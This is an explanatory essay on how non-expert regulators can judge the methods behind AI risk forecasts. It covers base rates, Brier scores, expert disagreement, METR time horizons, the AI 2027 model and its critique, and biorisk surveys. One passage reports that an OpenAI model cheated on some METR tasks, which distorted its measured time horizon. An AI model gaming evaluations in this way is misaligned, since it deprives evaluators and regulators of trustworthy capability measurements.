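# How non-expert regulators can scrutinize the methodology behind AI risk forecasts

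## What a risk forecast contains and why outsiders struggle to judge it

An AI risk forecast estimates how likely artificial intelligence is to reach some level of ability, or cause some kind of harm, by a given date. Research institutes, AI companies and forecasting platforms publish these forecasts, and governments weigh them when deciding whether and how soon to regulate AI. The decision-makers are ministers, legislators, agency officials and, when there is a lawsuit, judges. Few of them have any training in AI or forecasting. They cannot redo the work behind a forecast, and if they wait to see whether it comes true, they will be too late to act. They can examine its method instead. Courts and agencies have had to examine the methods of psychiatrists, statisticians, toxicologists and reactor engineers before, with very mixed success.

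### The parts of a forecast

In an invented example, a consultancy tells a European energy ministry in December 2026 that there is a 30% chance that, by the end of 2029, a cyberattack by AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) will cut off electricity to at least 100,000 customers in the European Union for a day or more. It gives a plausible range of 10% to 55%. The consultants ran the leading agents through the same set of hacking exercises every year. The agents solved 10% of the exercises in 2024, 20% in 2025 and 40% in 2026, and the consultants extended the curve to conclude that agents will solve nearly all of them well before 2029. They then put a 75% chance on criminals trying such an attack with agents that good and a 40% chance on an attempt succeeding, and multiplied the two to get 30%. The forecast will be checked against the grid regulator's incident report.

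A forecast's target is the event it predicts, including the date and the population covered. The ministry cares about blackouts, but the consultants measured skill at exercises, and a reader can easily mistake evidence about the exercises for evidence about blackouts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted and researchers checked, separates three targets that people tend to confuse: the first existence of a capability, its use in widespread products, and its measurable effect on society. Wording alone can move a date by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate for an even chance of machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, while for the full automation of labor it was 2116.

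The consultants' data are AI test scores, which can mislead in known ways. Test questions leak into the data that developers use to train their systems. Developers also tune systems to popular tests, and a test may not measure the skill its name suggests. Exercises with no defenders may reveal little about a grid that has a security team.

The model is the rule that turns data into a prediction. The consultants saw scores of 10%, 20% and 40% and assumed that the score doubles every year, which gives 80% for 2027 and an impossible 160% for 2028. Three points are too few to choose between this curve and an S-shaped one, which flattens as it nears 100%. The S-shaped curve fits the same points closely and gives about 61% for 2027 and 80% for 2028.

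Assumptions are the inputs that the forecaster supplies because the data do not. Someone judged the 75% and the 40%; no exercise score yields them. If the chance of a successful attack is 10% instead of 40%, the forecast falls from 30% to 7.5%. Rerunning a model with a different assumption to see how much the result changes is called a sensitivity analysis. It is one of the few checks that a lay reader can ask for and understand without help.

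The stated range of 10% to 55% suggests that the consultants have allowed for error, but it matters which errors they considered. They may have produced the range by varying the 40% figure between about 13% and 73% and holding everything else fixed. In that case, the range doesn't account for the possibility that the trend stalls or that they chose the wrong curve.

The last component is the resolution criteria, the written rule for deciding later whether the forecast came true. Attackers do not disclose how much of the work they left to software, so the regulator's investigators may be unable to tell whether AI agents mounted the attack, and both sides could then claim to have been right. Small differences in wording also matter. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes a tip for forecasters to watch the exact source that the criteria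 name, since newspapers sometimes print a significantly different number. Criteria can also narrow what is being forecast. Forecasting platforms need questions that somebody can settle, and Sarma and colleagues think the resulting narrow definitions probably make the platforms' dates for human-level AI earlier than those from surveys.

### Four kinds of forecast

Most published AI forecasts are one of four kinds or a mix of them. Trend extrapolation extends a measured series into the future. Examples of such series are the computation used to train leading models, which has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010, and the length of task that AI agents can complete, which the scenario *AI 2027* uses. Expert surveys ask many specialists for dates or probabilities, and tournaments and prediction markets also score or pay participants for accuracy. A compute-based model estimates how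 much computation human-level AI would need, often by comparison with the brain, and projects when developers will have that much. A risk model breaks a harm into a chain of steps and assigns a probability or quantity to each. The consultants' multiplication is a very short example.

### Base rates, calibration and the Brier score

A base rate is how often an event happens in the relevant group, before considering the particulars of the case. Suppose that cyberattacks of every kind had caused a blackout of that size in the European Union in one of the past twenty years. The base rate would be 5% a year, or about 14% over three years. The ministry could then ask what evidence justifies raising 14% to 30%, especially since the consultants' target excludes attacks that humans carry out themselves. Choosing the group is hard. If AI agents have never caused a blackout, the count for that narrower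 group is zero, but a count of zero over a few years doesn't mean the probability is zero. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* notes in its tips that a good base rate is difficult to find for fairly unique events, so the forecaster has to rely on the particulars.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 20% chance, about 20% of them happen. A single outcome cannot show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, so if the lights stay on through 2029, that neither confirms nor refutes the consultants' 30% estimate.

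The Brier score measures accuracy as the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not, so lower is better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not. Somebody who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time. If a forecaster gives 80% to each of ten events and eight of them happen, the average score is 0.16. This is better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, but anyone who knew only the base rate for that group would have earned the same score, and a forecaster has to beat the base rate to show skill.

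The score barely distinguishes between low probabilities, which matters when forecasting catastrophes. When a disaster does not happen, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance scores 0.0001 and one who gave it 10% scores 0.01. It would take a long run of such forecasts to tell the two forecasters apart, though a government would treat a 10% risk very differently from a 1% risk.

### Can a novice choose between experts?

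Suppose a second consultancy tells the ministry that the true figure is 2%. The legal philosopher Scott Brewer addressed this kind of situation in a 1998 article on scientific testimony in court, and his conclusion was pessimistic. He holds that a legitimate decision needs grounds, and that being right by luck is not enough. Dillon (2018) illustrates this standard in *Expertise on Trial* with a court that tosses a coin to decide whether a traffic light was red. The court would be right about half the time, but its verdict would still be illegitimate.

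According to Dillon, Brewer considers four ways a lay judge might pick an expert. Second-guessing the science directly requires knowledge the judge lacks. Looking for general failures of logic, such as self-contradiction, works only when the errors are obvious, and few are. The judge could go by how confident each expert seems, but confidence has no particular connection with being right. Credentials look more promising, but someone has to say which ones count, and someone else has to vouch for that person. Opposing experts also often have equally good credentials. Brewer concludes that when the experts are sincere and about equally credentialed, a non-expert will on average do no better than chance. He proposes giving the decision to someone with both legal authority and scientific training.

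That conclusion covers only evenly matched experts. Ribeiro's *No Need to Toss a Coin* examines a broader sceptical position, that non-experts can never justifiably decide between conflicting experts. In AI forecasting, though, the experts often are evenly matched, as Brewer's condition requires. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about dates and risks.

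Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, is more hopeful. The paper argues explicitly against the philosopher John Hardwig, who had called a layperson's reliance on experts necessarily blind, but it also answers much of Brewer. Goldman accepts that a novice usually cannot assess an expert's reasons, but argues that the novice may still have reasons to believe that one expert's reasons are better than the other's. Goldman names five sources of evidence: the arguments the experts exchange, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by "meta-experts" (which include formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. A later critique, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, describes this as assessing the testifiers instead of the issue, and grants that assessing the issue directly is extremely unpromising for a layperson. Goldman's examples include eclipses,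 car repairs and the first moon landing, each of which ends in a result that bystanders can see. All five sources are harder to rely on when the forecast is of an unprecedented AI disaster and officials must act before it happens.

A novice can first compare the experts' arguments and notice whether one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman counts this as a fair, though inconclusive, sign of greater expertise, but he distrusts smooth, quick replies because coaching can produce them. A debate about AI risk may not reveal such a difference. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists and "superforecasters" (generalists with excellent records on short-range questions) deliberated for months and still disagreed substantially about AI. A novice can still check simpler things, such as whether the consultants ever replied to the question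 about their 40%.

Goldman uses probability theory to show why agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert endorses 60% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Her endorsement multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 60/20, or 3. A novice who began at 10% (odds of 1 to 9) should move to 25% (3 to 9). If a second, equally reliable expert reached the same view independently, his endorsement multiplies the odds by 3 again and brings the novice to 50%. But if the second expert merely repeats the first, he would have agreed whether the claim was true or false, so the novice should stay at 25%, however many others repeat it too. The same is true of a colleague who only sometimes follows the first expert, as long as he is just as likely to follow her when she is wrong as when she is right.

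The most popular argument from agreement in AI forecasting is that surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved toward earlier dates for human-level AI. Sarma and colleagues think this consistency strengthens the evidence for earlier dates, but it does so only to the extent that the forecasters changed their estimates independently. Market prices often shift after a major model release, and survey respondents react to these releases too, so some of the agreement is probably several responses to the same news.

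Credentials are also an unreliable guide, because they don't certify skill at forecasting. A doctorate in machine learning shows that its holder understands AI systems, but not that they can put a date or a probability on something that has never happened. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that polled 272 specialists in AI risk, lists as a limitation that they are not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions. It adds that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their colleagues. According to the study, specialists also often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do, but this gap does not show which group is wrong.

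Interests and biases are the most useful evidence because they concern the forecaster, so a novice can look into them before the predicted event. Goldman cites a study of research on cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Sarma and colleagues point out that the AI firms that invest the most are often those that announce the earliest dates, so their spending is poor confirmation of their forecasts. An official who knows about such interests has reason to discount a forecast but can't tell by how much. This evidence is less helpful when both sides have something to gain or when a whole field shares a bias.

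Goldman thinks a track record may be the novice's best source of evidence about an expert. Ordinary people in 2000 couldn't tell whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and check. An astronomer whose predictions keep proving right therefore earns trust from people who know no astronomy. For a one-time event, this check comes too late to be useful. Sarma and colleagues report that the forecasting platform Metaculus has been well calibrated on resolved questions, but caution that skill on short-range questions may not carry over to unprecedented ones. A partial substitute is to check a forecast's assumptions, which can often be tested years before the forecast date. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published a compute-based model with a median date of around 2050. Progress then outpaced the model's assumptions, and analysts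 who put newer data into models of this type get dates around 2030.

### Courts can exclude, regulators must still choose

Brewer was writing about courts, which, unlike regulators, can end a case without settling the scientific question. A judge who finds an expert's method unsound can refuse to let the jury hear the evidence, which lawyers call gatekeeping. Hans and Saks (2018), in *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence*, find this paradoxical, since the judge is no more an expert than the jurors. But if plaintiffs cannot use their scientific evidence, they may be unable to meet their burden of proof, and the judge may rule against them without a trial or the case may collapse.

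A ministry that rejects the consultants' forecast still has to decide what to do about the grid. Leaving things as they are is sensible only if the risk is low, which is also an estimate. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes this as an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

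A regulator may not need a precise number to decide whether to act. Suppose a new security rule would cost €20 million and would prevent a blackout that costs €200 million. The rule pays for itself if the chance of the blackout is above 10%. The consultants' 30% and the invented base rate of 14% are both above that threshold, but the 7.5% from the sensitivity analysis is below it. So the ministry doesn't need to settle whether 30% is exactly right. It can focus on questioning the consultants about the chance that an attack succeeds, because that assumption could change the decision. The ministry can also revisit the question later, which a court generally cannot do after a verdict. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to decide in advance which observable events would make them reconsider, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own.

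## Forecasting AI capability: AI 2027 and the time-horizon trend

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, charts the length of task that the leading ones can complete. Forecasters extend the chart to estimate when AI will take over AI research, though no one can yet reliably measure how AI systems perform on software projects that take several weeks. The best-known forecast of this kind is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published in April 2025 with a mathematical model to support its dates. A physicist who claimed no expertise in AI soon wrote a detailed critique of the model. Changing an input and checking whether the result changed was enough to reveal one of the model's faults.

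### How METR measures a time horizon

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR estimates it. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Agents generally do worse on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a falling S-shaped (logistic) curve to the agent's results and finds the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

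The formula for such a curve is p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%. Take an agent with a two-hour horizon and, for simplicity, b = 1. Its predicted success is 80% on half-hour tasks and 20% on eight-hour tasks. METR also publishes 80% horizons, and an official who cares about reliability should ask for those, since in this example the 80% horizon is half an hour, compared with the headline figure of two hours.

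People often misread time horizons. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the agent works alone, and agents usually finish several times faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length and doesn't apply to each one. OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people in the comparison are like new hires who have never seen the project, so someone who knows it well would be faster. METR's tasks are also self-contained and have answers a computer can check. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

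Between 2019 and 2025 the time horizon of the leading systems doubled about every seven months. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its test set from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, a little over four months. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so part of the apparent acceleration came from the change in tasks.

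The evidence for the upper end of the chart is weak. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and uses estimates for the other 26. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. By June it could not settle on a figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left out runs with cheating, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

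METR has since tried to raise the ceiling with a new task set that includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents this November update, and the rest of its title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models remain weaker where success depends on judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, for example, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

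For a forecaster, the doubling time matters more than any single horizon, and it also seems more reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while treating the human times as uncertain. A systematic error in those times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This is because horizons that are all twice too long still double at the same rate. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could also change the doubling time, but this possibility is untested.

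Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, whereas difficulty climbs steadily with length outside that range. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so a doubling time fitted to those years may be too short for later years.

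### What the choice of curve does to a date

Suppose that the leading horizon is 8 hours and that a forecaster wants to know when it will reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. That is a 21-fold increase, or about 4.4 doublings, which would take 31 months if the horizon doubles every seven months and 18 months if it doubles every four. Counting from December 2026, the forecaster would predict either mid-2029 or mid-2028, and could cite METR's data for either date.

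If progress feeds on itself, each doubling might take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes seven months, the next two take 6.3 and 5.67 months, and so on. The first n doublings take 70 × (1 − 0.9^n) months in total, so 4.4 doublings take about 26 months. The total never reaches 70 months, however many doublings there are, so the curve passes any threshold in less than six years, whether it is a month of work or a million years.

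This curve also limits how much the starting point can affect the forecast. If the horizon today were 8 seconds instead of 8 hours, reaching 167 hours would take nearly 12 more doublings. That would delay the date by 83 months if every doubling took seven months, but by only 31 months if doubling times shrink as this curve assumes. No starting point, however low, could delay the curve's date by more than 44 months, so a forecaster who adopts it has committed to an early date almost regardless of what AI can do now.

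### The AI 2027 model and its critique

*AI 2027* describes month by month how AI might automate its own development and become superintelligent in 2027. Almost a million people visited its website in the first few weeks. Its authors considered 2027 plausible, but it was not their median estimate. Their timelines model forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person.

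One of the model's two methods extended METR's trend from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, with the first doubling taking four and a half months. Each forecaster chose the horizon at which a system would count as a superhuman coder. Eli Lifland chose ten years and Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half. They gave roughly equal weight to a constant doubling time and to one that shrinks by 10% with each doubling. The model then shortened the timeline further, on the assumption that AI would speed up AI research. It ran many times with randomly varied inputs to produce a range of dates.

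In June 2025 the computational physicist titotal published a critique of the model. AI 2027 had described the shrinking-doubling curve only in words, so titotal wrote it as an equation. With the model's central values, the horizon becomes infinite after 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. For later dates, the equation gives complex numbers, which mean nothing as lengths of time. A Reddit user had also tested the model by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most common arrival date was still mid-2026, and the median moved only to 2035.

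The authors varied most inputs at random but fixed the starting horizon and the 10% figure, and titotal found no explanation for choosing 10%. One of their arguments for acceleration also weakened the case for it. They noted that companies now release models sooner after training them. If a company once waited seven months and now waits one, its releases bunch together, and a chart of release dates will make progress look faster than it was. Titotal also found that a graph the authors had shared on social media did not match their model's output.

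Lifland and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo accepted several of these points and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They agreed that the graph did not represent the model's typical output, dropped the argument about release dates, and acknowledged that their choice of accelerating curve was fairly arbitrary. But they held to their main claim that superhuman coders by the end of 2027 were a serious possibility, and their updated model gave this a probability of roughly 25% to 40%. Without any built-in acceleration, the figure dropped substantially but stayed above 10%.

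Part of the dispute is about whether longer tasks eventually stop being harder. AI 2027 argues that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one day to ten, because a system that can do 100-year tasks has few new skills left to learn. Titotal doubts that this applies to current AI, because language models learn from examples, which are plentiful for short tasks and scarce for long ones. Nobody has data on 100-year tasks, so METR's chart cannot settle the question.

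The other part is about what a forecaster should do without data. The authors would rather include their best guess about an important factor than leave it out, and they called their model the least bad one available. That is a reasonable way to form an opinion, but an official who reads a date that depends on a guessed 10% learns what some well-informed people believe, and much less about where a measured trend leads. Lifland conceded that the forecast did not state this prominently. He hesitated to add a disclaimer because some readers might then dismiss the forecast as useless, though he thought it quite informative.

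The nanosecond test was a very crude sensitivity analysis, and a Reddit user could run it because the forecasters had published their code.

### How the dates moved in 2026

The group replaced its model around the turn of the year and began revising its forecasts every few months. The revisions are hard to compare because the forecast milestone changed as well as the predicted date.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
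|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Superhuman coder | Lifland's median: 2030 (his model's output: December 2028) |
| Around January 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median: late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo: 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the authors: likely in 2027 |

An "automated coder" is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. A "superhuman AI researcher" is a later milestone, reached when the company would prefer AI alone to a team of the world's best human researchers.

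*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) lists the reasons for the April revision. Some came from measurement, such as METR's new task set and its results for newer models. Another was that Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon he required of an automated coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months. The change may well have been justified, but METR's chart doesn't show what horizon an automated coder needs.

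By August the forecasters had concluded that it was unclear whether any finite time horizon would mark an automated coder. They gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo's central guesses were an uplift of 2 today, a required uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months for the amount above 1. The amount above 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The weak point is the estimate of today's uplift. Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift at about 4, which would shorten the wait to 13 months. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR believes this is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04, the wait would be 44 months.

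The largest change came in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used this estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of a speedup that large by November at under 4%. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

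When an outcome appears to happen after a model gave it less than a 4% chance, there is good reason to distrust either the model or the measurement. The measurement is hard to check. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its own range for the acceleration is 1.3 to 3. Lifland and colleagues kept the model runs that matched the new estimate and discarded the others, which gave a median of February 2027. That date relies on the few runs that matched, and they could have matched for the wrong reasons. Simpler extrapolations in the same post give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly because of the urgency and may have made errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the conclusion.

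### Costa's audit of the evidence

Fabricio Costa set out to build a capability forecast of his own and found that the public data could not support it. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, turned the attempt into an audit of 62 AI systems with a cutoff of 12 August 2026. Five questions guided it, and in plain words they are:

1. Does the forecast say exactly what it is about, and which population it covers?
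2. Do enough systems have measurements of both the thing that is supposed to drive progress and the ability in question?
3. When a test changed, did anyone work out how old scores translate into new ones, or did the forecaster simply join the two series?
4. Does the record include the conditions behind each score, such as the tools and computing budget that the system had?
5. Does the stated uncertainty allow for measurements that share a source or that nobody has replicated?

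Many forecasts, including the AI Futures Project's newer model, link an AI system's ability to the computation that goes into it. On the second question, Costa found estimates of training computation for 43 of the 62 systems and METR horizons for 26, but only seven systems had both. Forecasters cannot treat the missing figures as missing at random, because METR's horizons in the sample cover only closed models, whose developers rarely disclose computation.

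On the third question, Costa compared the old and new versions of METR's task set, using seven models that had scores on both. One doubling on the old version corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. For example, METR's figures put GPT-5's horizon at 26 times that of an early GPT-4 on the old version and 61 times on the new one, so the gap grew by more than a doubling. Seven models is a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for the 1.2 runs from 1.02 to 1.39, so the new version may stretch the scale only slightly. But a forecaster who joins the two series without checking assumes that it doesn't stretch the scale at all.

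The fifth question concerns independence. Of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, 52 came from METR's time-horizon programme. They share tasks, scoring rules and statistical choices, so an error in any of these would affect all 52. Costa calculates that the whole record is equivalent to fewer than two equally represented sources. He does not blame METR, whose careful documentation made the audit possible, but no comparable programme exists to check its results against. The forecasters are also not entirely separate from the measurers, since Jurkovic and Cotra now work at METR.

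Costa's sample is one researcher's selection, so another selection would give somewhat different percentages. Companies may also hold better private data, which would help their own forecasts but not a regulator who has only the public record. Costa still thinks dated forecasts can be useful if forecasters show where the measurements end and the extrapolation begins.

### How capability forecasts have scored

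The target dates of some AI forecasts have now passed. In a survey at the start of 2025, 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of that year. Most respondents with experience in AI had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, analyzed the results with the survey's organizers.

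| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
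| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Most of the benchmark forecasts were good, especially since a forecast of no change would have been badly wrong on all five. Some respondents had an advantage because the organizers updated the reference figures after OpenAI's o3 model had raised the SWE-bench score to 72%.

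The forecasts were less accurate outside the benchmarks. Revenue was almost twice the median prediction, even though the respondents were probably more optimistic about AI progress than most people. The starting figure was out of date, and the correct one was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. Public concern, however, rose far less than the respondents predicted.

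The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were in four areas. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and 65% for autonomy. OpenAI raised all three ratings. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, though three questions are too few to judge the forecasters. Nobody could score the fourth question, on persuasion, because OpenAI had dropped the category.

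*AI 2027* also made dated predictions. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on its quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this to about 75% as more data came in. They deserve credit for making checkable predictions and grading them, but they also chose how to aggregate the results. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given an initial estimate of 75%.

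Cotra came third among the 421 respondents, so her next forecast is a useful test. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a range of about 15 to 40. By early March, when Claude Opus 4.6 had reached an estimated 12 hours, she already thought her forecasts were much too conservative. That judgment is uncertain, because the confidence interval for the Opus 4.6 estimate extended from below her range to above it. METR's May notice also covers everything above 16 hours, so the original task set cannot measure most of her range.

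### Why a good year says little about a decade

The survey offers direct evidence that accuracy over one year does not identify the better long-range forecaster. Epoch AI found that respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The two groups predicted different benchmark scores on average, but they often disagree about 2030 for other reasons. Benchmarks leave out much of what people do at work, so a person can expect scores to rise sharply and still think that human-level AI is decades away.

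Over one year, a time horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold, and one that doubles every four months grows 8-fold, a difference of a factor of 2.4. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spanned a factor of 12, so a single year's result could easily fit both trends. Over five years, the horizons grow about 380-fold and 33,000-fold, a difference of a factor of 86. By the time regulators can clearly tell from the data which trend is right, much of the period the forecast was meant to inform will be over.

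A benchmark trend is also a poor guide to workplace performance unless the two move together. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such extrapolations with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the horizons extrapolated from METR's trend were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios were above 110. Naam converted the extrapolated values from an index of benchmark scores rather than using METR measurements, and the companies may define a task differently from METR. A gap this large is compatible with METR's own warning about messier work, but it is a much bigger problem for forecasters who treat a one-month horizon on METR's tasks as the ability to do a month of any researcher's job.

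Sarma and colleagues consider three forecasting inputs predictive: growth in computing power, which follows from the economics of hardware; capital investment, because investors lose money if they are wrong; and scaling laws, which relate the resources used in training a model to its performance. Computing power and investment are resources for building AI, and scaling laws mostly predict how well a model fits its data, not whether it can replace a researcher. To estimate a date for automated research from these inputs, a forecaster also needs to know how computation relates to ability, and Costa could find data on that link for only seven systems.

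Sarma and colleagues also say that the field has too few resolved forecasts to establish how well calibrated its forecasters are. They want institutions independent of the AI companies to challenge influential models with the rigor applied to climate and economic models. These institutions would question the core assumptions, publish sensitivity analyses and compare predictions with outcomes. After *AI 2027* appeared, titotal did much of this work in their spare time.

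## Forecasting AI harm: biological misuse and catastrophe

A forecast of harm has to cover what people do as well as what AI can do. Before an AI system that answers virologists' questions can contribute to an epidemic, somebody has to want to cause one, get hold of a laboratory and materials, do the work correctly and escape notice. Researchers have estimated the probability of this whole sequence, and of AI killing a tenth of humanity. Some intermediate predictions can already be checked. AI matched virologists on a test sooner than forecasters expected, but it helped beginners in a laboratory less than they expected.

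### The 2025 study of biological risk

The largest survey of expert opinion on AI and biological weapons is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, from July 2025. The institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3%.

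Participants then considered 13 scenarios in which AI had gained some new ability by early 2026. In one, AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. The median specialist's estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5% in that scenario. If the yearly risk stayed constant, such an epidemic would occur about once every 333 years at 0.3% and once every 67 years at 1.5%. Since each epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, the expected toll would rise from at least 300 deaths a year to at least 1,500, which could justify a government spending five times as much on prevention.

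Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity organization SecureBio then tested this and found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched them by April 2025. The date was the part of the forecast that a test could check, and most participants were off by at least five years.

The specialists' estimate may not now be 1.5%, even though the condition for that figure has been met. They expected the result after 2030, so when they had to imagine it happening in early 2026, they may have pictured AI advancing surprisingly fast on every front. Part of the 1.5% would then reflect that broader progress rather than the test score. After learning how soon AI passed, they might also decide that the test was a weaker sign of danger than they had thought.

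A second survey gives some support to this doubt. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the institute questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists later in 2025, months after o3 had matched the top team. The respondents' median probability for an outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. The comparison is rough because the panel was different, but there is no sign of a fivefold jump. The second survey also defined the event slightly more broadly, by including outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, which should have raised the estimate.

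### What five quiet years would show

Nobody can check the 0.3% or the 1.5% the way SecureBio checked the date. Suppose officials think the two figures equally plausible, and five years then pass without an epidemic of this kind. The chance of that is 0.997⁵, or 98.5%, if the yearly risk is 0.3%, and 0.985⁵, or 92.7%, if it is 1.5%. The first chance is only 1.06 times the second, so the officials' confidence in the lower figure should rise from 50% to 51.5%.

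At that rate, it would take about 190 years without an epidemic to favor the lower figure by ten to one, and the risk would have to stay constant throughout, which is unrealistic for a technology that changes every few months. An epidemic would be much stronger evidence, favoring the higher figure by a factor of five. That would still leave a one-in-six chance that the lower figure was right, and officials would get this evidence only after the harm had occurred.

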